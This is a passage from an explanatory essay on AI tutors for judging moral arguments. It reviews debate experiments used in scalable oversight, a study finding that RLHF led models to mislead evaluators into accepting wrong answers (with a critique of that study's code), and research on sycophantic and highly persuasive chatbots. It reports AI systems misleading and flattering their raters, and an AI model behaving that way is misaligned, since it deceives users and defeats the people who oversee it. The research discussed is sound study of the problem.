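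Ana is right that they may, and she may even be right that this matters more. But she has given a reason on the other side without finding anything wrong with the argument's own reason. Moral questions worth arguing about nearly always have reasons on both sides, so she will nearly always be able to think of one. If she habitually treats every opposing reason as a flaw, she will reject many sound arguments and feel rigorous while doing it.

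A careless tutor would encourage the habit of objecting to everything if it praised Ana for every objection. A contrarian tutor encourages the habit by example, because it raises objections whether or not they are any good. Practice arguments that are all flawed, like LFTutor's texts or the five bad arguments at the start of Hruschka and Appel's lesson, encourage it too.

The mixture of arguments can make Ana stricter even if the tutor never praises anything. On the bell-curve model, let x be how sound an argument seems to her, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. At that point the curve for sound arguments is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for flawed ones. If a share q of the practice arguments are flawed, then an argument is more likely to be sound than flawed when

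(1 − q) × e^(d′x) > q

Ana will make the fewest mistakes in practice if she accepts an argument only when this holds, so her best threshold is

c = ln[q / (1 − q)] / d′

The table shows where this puts her if her d′ is 1.05, the value for discerning Ana in the earlier example.

| Flawed arguments in practice | Best threshold c | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
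| Half | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Three quarters | 1.05 | 30% | 6% |
| Nine in ten | 2.09 | 6% | 0.4% |

If nine in ten of the practice arguments are flawed, Ana does best to reject nearly everything, including 94% of the sound arguments. This is rational during practice. But if she kept the same threshold on a test with equal numbers of sound and flawed arguments, she would get only 53% right, compared with 70% for a neutral threshold at the same d′. If all the practice arguments are flawed, she can get every one right by rejecting them without reading them.

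Half of the practice arguments should therefore be sound, and the tutor should randomize the order so that Ana can't guess which kind is next. As in her test, sound and sophistical arguments should appear equally often on each side of every question.

Mixing will not help much unless Ana finds out how she did. If she rejects a sound argument and nobody tells her, she has no reason to change. She should get feedback on every argument after she has judged it, and the feedback should explain her mistakes on sound arguments as carefully as her mistakes on flawed ones. Here the tutor would tell her that deaths on the waiting list are a strong reason for opt-out, then ask whether those deaths make it any less true that an opt-in system protects people who never fill in a form. They don't, so the argument is still sound, and Ana can go on preferring opt-out for her own reason.

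Better still, the tutor could ask two separate questions, whether the stated reason supports the conclusion and what someone might say on the other side. Asking for "the most serious flaw" implies that there is one, even if students can answer that there isn't. With the second question, Ana can make her point about the waiting list without counting it against the argument. She should earn as much credit for writing that she finds no flaw in a sound argument as for naming the flaw in a flawed one.

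The tutor should raise a tempting but bad objection to some sound arguments and ask Ana to answer it. For example, it might object that the argument for opt-in fails because most people favour donation. To reply, she has to see that the argument is about the minority who don't. A contrarian tutor would be good at producing such objections, but it would have to tell her afterwards which ones were bad.

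At the end of each session, the tutor should report the share of sound arguments that Ana accepted and the share of flawed ones that she rejected. If she accepted nine of ten sound arguments but rejected only four of ten flawed ones, she needs practice finding flaws. If she accepted only four of ten sound arguments but rejected nine of ten flawed ones, the tutor should give her more arguments to defend, but half of the arguments it asks her to judge should still be flawed.

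None of the experiments above compared practice on a mix of sound and flawed arguments with practice on flawed arguments only. A trial could randomly assign people to practise with the same tutor, and on the same number of arguments, in one of three ways: flawed arguments only, a mix without feedback, or a mix with feedback. A fourth group would practise on the mix with a printed answer key and no AI system. Everyone would take an unaided test on new topics a week or two later.

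If this reasoning is right, people who practised only on flawed arguments should have the highest threshold, c, and accept the fewest sound arguments. Feedback on a mixture of sound and flawed arguments should raise d′ and keep the threshold near neutral. Comparison with the group given a printed key would show how much of that effect is due to the AI tutor. The gains may be small, as they were in the experiment that added feedback exercises to games such as Bad News.

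## Human judges in AI debates

So far Ana has dealt with one AI system at a time. If it defends a bad argument skilfully, she has to find the flaw herself. In a debate, a second AI system tries to find the flaw for her, and she decides which of the two is right.

Researchers have mostly studied such debates to learn whether people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge's task still resembles Ana's, because one side argues as persuasively as it can for a false answer, and the judge has to work out which side that is.

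### Why debate might favour the truth

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, they will reward both, and models may learn to mislead them (covered in a later case).

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning side. This favours the truth only if refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. It may be, because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent with the evidence, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one inconsistency.

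The flawed argument for opt-out organ donation is an easy case because an opponent could rebut it in one sentence, by pointing out that people can also refuse under an opt-in system.

Other lies are harder to expose. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier debates about physics problems in which the dishonest side could give a long argument with many steps. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say which step contained the mistake, so a judge might not be able to tell the argument from a long honest one. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their own debates, but it could be one for moral arguments that run for pages.

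Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent adds. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions.

### Stories the judge can't read

The first experiments used hard questions about short stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues tested debates of one or two turns. Judges also had 90 seconds to skim the story, and the debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

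Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, who saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. Nineteen people, most of them student debaters at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

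In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

Hiding the story probably made debate more useful, because judges who can't read it depend on what the debaters reveal, and one quotation may settle the question. But Michael and colleagues also allowed longer debates and questions from the judge, so we can't say how much of the improvement over the 2022 results came from hiding the text. A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others provides more direct evidence, though its judges were language models. It found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when nothing was hidden.

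Ana, too, can usually see the whole argument, so a debater can only point out something she could have noticed herself. That may still help her, but the large gains in these two experiments are a poor guide to how much. Debate might help her more when a moral argument depends on facts she doesn't know.

The judges' experience may also have mattered. Michael and colleagues told judges the correct answer after every debate and ranked them on a leaderboard. The better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, but some may have been good from the start. Practice might help judges avoid some mistakes. In 38% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. But in 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and practice at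 judging would help less with that.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. Their 88% accuracy therefore reflects selection as well as training, and untrained people might do worse.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In the largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited about 690 people with no special training for five experiments on ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. They kept 507 responses after excluding some people, such as those who failed an attention check. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific ones.

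An experiment on debate went like this:

1. People chose between the two general statements. Those who chose correctly were "grounded" judges and the others "erroneous" ones, and the researchers kept the two groups roughly equal.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For example, either the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or it paid for research into them and decided that they weren't viable.
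3. They read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.
4. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

In the supersonic debate, the honest side said that the airliner Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. This reply is good reasoning from a false premise, and people need to know about Concorde to reject it. The debates therefore tested knowledge at least as much as the ability to judge reasoning.

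| | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

In the debate group, 19 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way. The gain was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

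The debate group gained 16 points partly because it started so low. Its final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% interval from about 47% to 68%, so on these figures alone the judges might still have been guessing. Its final accuracy also wasn't significantly higher than the consultancy group's. The debate group earned more, an average of £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for the consultancy group, which may have affected how hard people tried.

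Two of the other experiments provide better evidence. Their participants also judged a debate alone before discussing it with other people or with language models. Among all 324 people who read a debate on the question they judged, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. If we treat their answers as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 5 to 16 points. Debate therefore helped, but people were still wrong about 40% of the time.

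The true figure could be a little higher or lower, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no experts checked them. For example, they counted as true the general statement that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but whether that is true depends on what one calls an organ.

Discussion with other people did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. Voting seemed to help more. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. But three judges who are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes will produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, so a panel can do better than its members without any of them becoming a better judge.

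When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not significant.

### A related question

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on transfer, in which people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For instance, after the debate about the 1970s, they might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

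Judges were 50.6% accurate on a question before reading a debate about it, and 58.4% accurate on a related question afterwards. The difference doesn't measure improvement, because the second question may have been easier. Carro and colleagues therefore compared the 58.4% with chance and found no significant difference (the interval runs from 49% to 67%).

The results still suggest that the benefit transferred, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the question they had read about. But the interval for the difference between these figures runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, which is wide enough to include both complete transfer and no transfer.

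The most promising result is that the 48 people who began with the false general belief that supersonic aircraft never existed got 31% right on the first question and 48% on the related one. We would expect an improvement like this if they had dropped that belief. Confirming that they did would require a comparison group that answered the related question without reading a debate.

Ana needs to learn how to judge arguments, and even complete transfer of this kind would not amount to that. Someone who learns that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact to answer many questions about supersonic flight without having learned how to judge arguments.

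### People who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on it and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. These 68 judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. The judges could not check these sources.

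| | Accuracy before | After debate | Accuracy before | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The overall figures come from 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics, while consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. The researchers suggest that debate evens out the effect of prior beliefs. The pattern is consistent with this, but the effect of belief did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy (p = 0.13).

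The comparison was not randomised either. Everyone did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They may benefit more from any kind of help. Their accuracy before the debates was nearly the same as the whole group's before the consultancies, so a large difference in knowledge is unlikely, but they may have read more carefully.

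The study also covered climate claims, but only language models judged those.

### When the consultant is wrong

In a consultancy experiment, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so the results show how often people accept a persuasive case for something false. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to calculate this, and the table shows how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant.

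| The consultant's answer | Consultant right | Consultant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's first answer | 90% of 135 | 81% of 90 |
| Opposite to the judge's first answer | 75% of 83 | 51% of 140 |
| All sessions | 84% of 218 | 63% of 230 |

The 63% corresponds to false acceptance in Ana's test. It overstates how often the consultant misled people, because in 39% of sessions they already held the wrong answer that the consultant then defended. But when they started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they gave it up about half the time.

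Signal detection theory can show how the consultant affected the judge. Let H be the share of consultants with the right answer whose answer the judge accepted, and F the share of consultants with the wrong answer whose answer the judge accepted.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the consultancy | 62% | 39% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After the consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

Judges became much more willing to agree with the consultant but hardly better at telling whether the consultant was right. Ana's answers followed the same pattern in the deference row of her first signal detection table. In both cases, we can't tell from the figures whether people deferred or found bad reasons convincing. The judges' results are also less certain than 448 sessions would suggest, because only 68 people took part.

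The earlier table also shows myside bias. People agreed with the consultant in 86% of sessions when it supported their first answer and in 60% when it opposed that answer. The threshold c was −1.07 in the first case and −0.34 in the second, so the bias was 0.73.

Overall accuracy hides these effects. It was 61% before the consultancies and 60% after, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer lowered it slightly more than those arguing for the right answer raised it.

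Consultants arguing for the wrong answer also succeed more often when they are more skilled. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, often because it lied badly. When skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, the judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues similarly found that, with language models as judges, accuracy rose when they made debaters more persuasive and fell when they made consultants more persuasive.

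The best argument for giving Ana a second adviser is that as chatbots become more persuasive, a single chatbot that is wrong becomes more dangerous to her, while an honest opponent should become better at exposing its errors. The experiments support this for questions about a hidden text, but for moral arguments it is still only a hope.

### Confidence and the Brier score

Ana will sometimes be wrong however good her judgement is, so it helps if she knows when to doubt herself. People are well calibrated if they are right about as often as their confidence implies, for instance seven times in ten when they say they are 70% sure.

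Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score. For each answer, let p be the person's confidence as a proportion, and let o be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of

(p − o)²

A lower score is better. If Ana is 90% sure, she scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| | Brier score before | Brier score after |
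|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Before getting any help, people did slightly worse than if they had always said they were 50% sure. Debate made them slightly better than that, and consultancy made them much worse.

A better Brier score does not have to mean better calibration, because accuracy affects it too. Suppose that people always state the same confidence p and are right a share a of the time. Their average score is

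a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the penalty for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The second is the best score a judge could get at that level of accuracy. If Ana is right 70% of the time and always says 70%, she scores 0.21. If she always says 95%, her score worsens to 0.27, even though she makes no more mistakes.

In the debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, which lowers the second term from 0.233 to 0.210. This drop accounts for a little over half of the improvement in the Brier score, so better calibration may explain only the rest. In the consultancies, accuracy hardly changed, and the score worsened almost entirely because people were too sure of wrong answers. This division is rough, because real people are surer of some answers than of others.

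The confidence scale makes the scores harder to interpret. People first chose true or false and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some gave ratings below 40. Someone who thought their answer was only 30% likely to be right should have chosen the other one, so the people who gave low ratings probably meant that they were unsure. Ana's scale should run from 50% to 100%.

The other experiments found a similar difference between debate and consultancy. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancy raised average confidence by 16 points with no gain in accuracy. In Michael and colleagues' study, confidence matched accuracy better after debates between people than after consultancies, but judges who were more than 90% sure were overconfident in both. The study's scoring rule penalized this overconfidence heavily. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had assigned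 to the right answer, minus a small deduction for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer a 50% chance scored −1, and one who gave it a 1% chance scored −6.6.

### Moral questions without an answer key

All these results depend on researchers knowing the right answer. They can tell whether a debate corrected or misled a judge who changes sides on whether supersonic airliners existed, but not a judge who changes sides on whether it is right to break a promise to protect a friend.

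Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran debates and consultancies on 145 questions of this kind, mostly moral dilemmas. The judge was also a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the study isn't evidence about people, but it shows what can be measured without an answer key. The researchers could count how often each debater won, but they could not calculate accuracy, so they could not say whether the judge had sided with the better argument.

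In one study of AI debates, the measures of persuasiveness and quality gave opposite results. Before the debates, the researchers recorded which answer each debating model gave consistently and treated this as its belief. Models won more often when they defended that answer. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated the ones against the debater's own answer as clearer and more relevant. Because the questions had no answer key, neither result shows which arguments were sound.

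Researchers can detect some of a judge's faults without an answer key. When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in nearly every pairing. A good judge's verdict shouldn't depend on who speaks last, so researchers could let each side go last in half of Ana's debates and see whether her verdict changes.

A judge who passes this check may still judge badly. Ana's uncle, for example, would be consistent because he accepts every argument against the death penalty. When the two sides in Carro and colleagues' study wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge picked the same answer in about 85% of the debates on a given dilemma, whichever models were arguing. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

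Designers can avoid the problem by making the debate about an argument instead of a moral conclusion. For example, the debate could be about the flawed argument that the state should execute murderers because execution ensures they never go free. One debater says this reason supports execution over life imprisonment, and the other says it doesn't. The designers know which debater is right because they planted the flaw.

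The honest debater would point out that murderers imprisoned for life never walk free either. The dishonest one might reply that executing them is cheaper than guarding them for decades. Whether or not that is true, it is a new reason and doesn't defend the original one. Ana has to notice the change of subject or see the honest debater point it out. In another debate, the argument would be sound and the dishonest debater would attack it, so she couldn't judge every debate correctly by always siding with the critic.

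Researchers could then calculate H, F and a Brier score without deciding whether the death penalty is right. They could also run consultancies in which a single adviser defends a flawed argument or attacks a sound one, and count how often Ana agrees with the adviser.

### Help during a debate and skill afterwards

A judge may do well in such debates only because the arguments help. In every experiment with human judges described here, people gave their final verdicts after reading or hearing the arguments, so accuracy measures how well the person and the debaters did together. Similarly, the scores of the students who solved more mathematics problems while they had GPT-4 measured how well they did with its help.

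Carro and colleagues could not measure learning across debates because each person judged only one. Rahman and colleagues' study comes a little closer, since people judged each claim alone before they got any help. By the time of the debates, they had completed an average of 6.6 consultancies. Their first judgments were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions, a difference small enough to be chance. There was therefore no sign that the consultancies had taught them a useful general skill. But many of these claims depend on medical knowledge, so even a real improvement in judging arguments might not have made their first judgments more accurate. The data are public, so someone could check whether first judgments improved from one debate to the next.

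Judging debates could plausibly teach people something. Ana sees an argument and an attempt to refute it side by side, and she has to decide whether the refutation works. She might start asking what an opponent would say when she reads an argument without a rebuttal. But she might equally get used to waiting for the opponent to find the flaw, and stop looking for it herself.

A trial could distinguish between these possibilities. One group would judge debates about whether arguments with known labels are flawed, and learn the answer after each debate. A second would judge the same arguments alone and then read only the honest debater's case, which is an ordinary explanation. A third would practise with a printed answer key and no AI system. All three groups would practise for the same amount of time and later take a test without help. If the debate group did best during practice but no better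 than the others on the later test, debate would be a good way to advise Ana but would teach her no better than explanations or an answer key.

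## Models trained on human approval

In the debates, researchers told an AI system to argue for the wrong answer. A chatbot might also learn to do this without being told, if the people who rate its answers reward convincing but wrong ones.

### How a model learns from ratings

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three main steps:

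1. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).
3. The language model answers many more questions and the reward model scores the answers. Developers adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

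Suppose someone asks whether the freedom to refuse is a reason to prefer opt-out organ donation. One answer is a warm, fluent yes that describes how easy it is to refuse. The other is no, because people can refuse under either system. If 73% of raters prefer the first answer, the reward model learns to score it one point higher, and the third step makes the language model write more answers like it. The raters missed the flaw in the first answer, and the method rewards whatever they approve of, so the model learns to mislead people even though nobody wanted it to.

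Raters may also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also cites work in which models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective the user presented. Ana and her uncle could each conclude that the same chatbot shared their view of the death penalty.

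### Reading and programming under a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLHF makes models better at misleading people. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem, and call the effect "unintended sophistry" to distinguish it from misleading behavior that researchers build into a model on purpose.

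In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, including teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to judge the answer and could see the passage next to the argument. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten experienced programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own tests.

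The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one made for that task and one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they based the reward on the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate a person's careless check.

After training, the models got people's approval more often but were no better at either task. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work.

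| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong work about 60% more often than before.

Less effort from the evaluators doesn't explain the change. In the reading task, people used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

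Wen and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answers changed after training. One argument from the original model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, with more believable invented evidence and subtler causal fallacies. On one programming problem, the trained model's incorrect program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, and its tangled loops made it hard to read. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

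### Why approval alone looks like progress

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. As before, H is the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong ones. Then

approval = pH + (1 − p)F

Approval can rise because the model is right more often, or because people accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose the reading model is right half the time and people accept 75% of its right answers (an invented figure). When F, the share of wrong answers people accept, rises from 41% to 65%, approval rises from 58% to 70%. If F had stayed at 41%, the model would have had to be right 85% of the time for approval to reach 70%. A company that tracked only approval couldn't tell whether the model had improved that much or hadn't improved.

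F may rise because the model has become better at defending wrong answers in particular, or because all its arguments have become more persuasive. On the bell-curve model, a uniform gain in persuasiveness that raised F from 41% to 65% would also raise H from 75% to 90% and leave d′ unchanged. People's overall error rate would still rise, from about 33% to 37%. A test of unintended sophistry should therefore report H and d′ alongside F.

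### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may come from bugs in the training. They had planned to build on the experiment and started by rerunning the reading task with the general reward model. At first they got the same pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling. But each model they trained chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

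They searched the code for the cause and found two problems:

- The reward model never saw the passage. It saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward plausibility but had no way to check whether a claim about the passage was true.
- The language model saw only the opening of the passage. According to GPT-4o, which they used to check, about 86–88% of these openings did not contain enough information to settle the question.

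A model in this position usually can't work out the right answer, and it earns its reward by sounding right. As a check, the original team had rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy rose and false acceptance increased much less, which they took as a sign that their code worked. But this check used the answer key instead of the reward model, so it could not reveal that the reward model lacked the passage.

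Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole passage. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This reversal doesn't show that the missing text caused the whole problem. When the researchers cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new instructions must explain part of the difference. Their summary attributes the whole problem to the missing text, which this result doesn't support.

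They corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. A model that is right 72% of the time might still have learned to defend its wrong answers more convincingly, so we don't know whether people would have accepted wrong answers more often after the corrections. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

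Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products that learned from their users' feedback. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard training, which uses ratings from paid annotators.

### The reply, and what is still usable

The original team replied that they had chosen the limits deliberately. Raters rarely have time to check a long text, so the team gave the reward model no passage in order to imitate them. The team had not told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for deception, and judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the story either. Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as verified quotations, and that the paper never explained the choice.

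The paper's appendix omits the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it, so a reader could easily assume the list is abbreviated.

The reply is a fair defence of studying raters who can't check what they read. But it fits poorly with the paper's description of its method as a standard pipeline, and the people in the reading task had the passage in front of them. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when training rewards only plausibility than of what ordinary training does.

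The bugs affect the explanation of why the models became more persuasive, but not the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. The researchers compared the two versions on questions that both had got wrong. If they had scored each version on its own mistakes, the trained model's mistakes might have been harder to spot only because they came from harder questions. Developers of a moral tutor could make the same comparison whenever they update it, measuring separately how often people accept its flawed arguments and its sound ones.

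### Tutors tuned on learners' ratings

Chandna and colleagues say the problem has already occurred when feedback comes from users, as it would if a company tuned a moral tutor on learners' ratings. Ana can rate a lesson as soon as it ends, but its purpose is to help her judge new arguments later. She may prefer a smooth explanation to finding the flaw herself. In the meal-planning experiment, people similarly gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice.

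Ratings are already the usual way to judge AI tutors. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten recent papers they examined, all of which tested educational AI systems with real students, relied on satisfaction surveys and students' estimates of what they had learned. Such estimates are unreliable because students tend to mistake ease for understanding. In a dataset with a rating for each response, Kobler and colleagues found no correlation between satisfaction and their measures of whether students were using the chatbot to learn. These measures describe how students behaved, not what they could do afterwards. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) reports only weak or inconsistent links between students' helpfulness ratings and most teaching qualities of an AI tutor's feedback.

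Agreeable chatbots can also leave users' mistakes uncorrected. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 students debugged machine-learning models with chatbots. They corrected fewer of their misconceptions and followed irrelevant or wrong advice more often with the more sycophantic chatbot.

Ratings of moral lessons may be especially unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled opinion, particularly on questions of value, so they make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

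People sometimes like the lessons that teach them most. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a Socratic tutor that guided students back to the right answer after each mistake improved their learning of the skills they practised. It also made them more interested and less frustrated, although they spent nearly twice as long practising. Tuning a model on ratings would do little harm where ratings and learning rise together, so developers need to measure both.

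Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared approval with results in shopping advice, not tutoring. They trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the advice and another on ratings given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. An AI judge gave the ratings in both cases. They then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the chatbots, which they used to look for a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

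| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after getting advice, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, but the first led them to much worse choices. In simulations of a chatbot advising students on courses, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered usefulness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, but in a shopping test it also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

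A tutor's developers could use the same remedy and base the reward on what learners can do later without help. *StudentBench* compared 13 AI tutors by students' gains on an unaided test, although it did not use those gains to train them. Waiting a week for each result would slow training. Simulated students could give faster results, but those results may not hold for real students. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adapts a tutor's style to simulated students' choices, but cautions that real students may choose differently and that the style a student prefers may not teach best.

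The choice of test would matter as much as the delay. The tutor's reward should depend on d′, a measure of how well Ana distinguishes sound arguments from flawed ones. If the tutor were rewarded only when she rejected flawed arguments, it could succeed by making her suspicious of every argument.

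## Adversaries that adapt to the learner

A learner can pass a test of flawed arguments by memorising the kinds of flaw it contains. Suppose Ana's tutor has taught her to spot circular arguments, equivocation and irrelevant premises, and her test uses only those. She may reject nine in ten of the test's flawed arguments and still fall for almost any argument that proves too much. A real persuader would soon find this weakness, because they could keep trying different kinds of argument until one worked.

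Human persuaders also adapt to their listeners, but they get tired. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that AI systems don't, and that they can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. To show how Ana would cope with such a system, a test needs an adaptive adversary, which chooses its flawed arguments based on what she has accepted before.

### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

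| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

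The AI system's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate experiment, and its other leads come from a pooled analysis. The coached debaters, who included four world champions, had picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching tool showed them what the AI system would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results.

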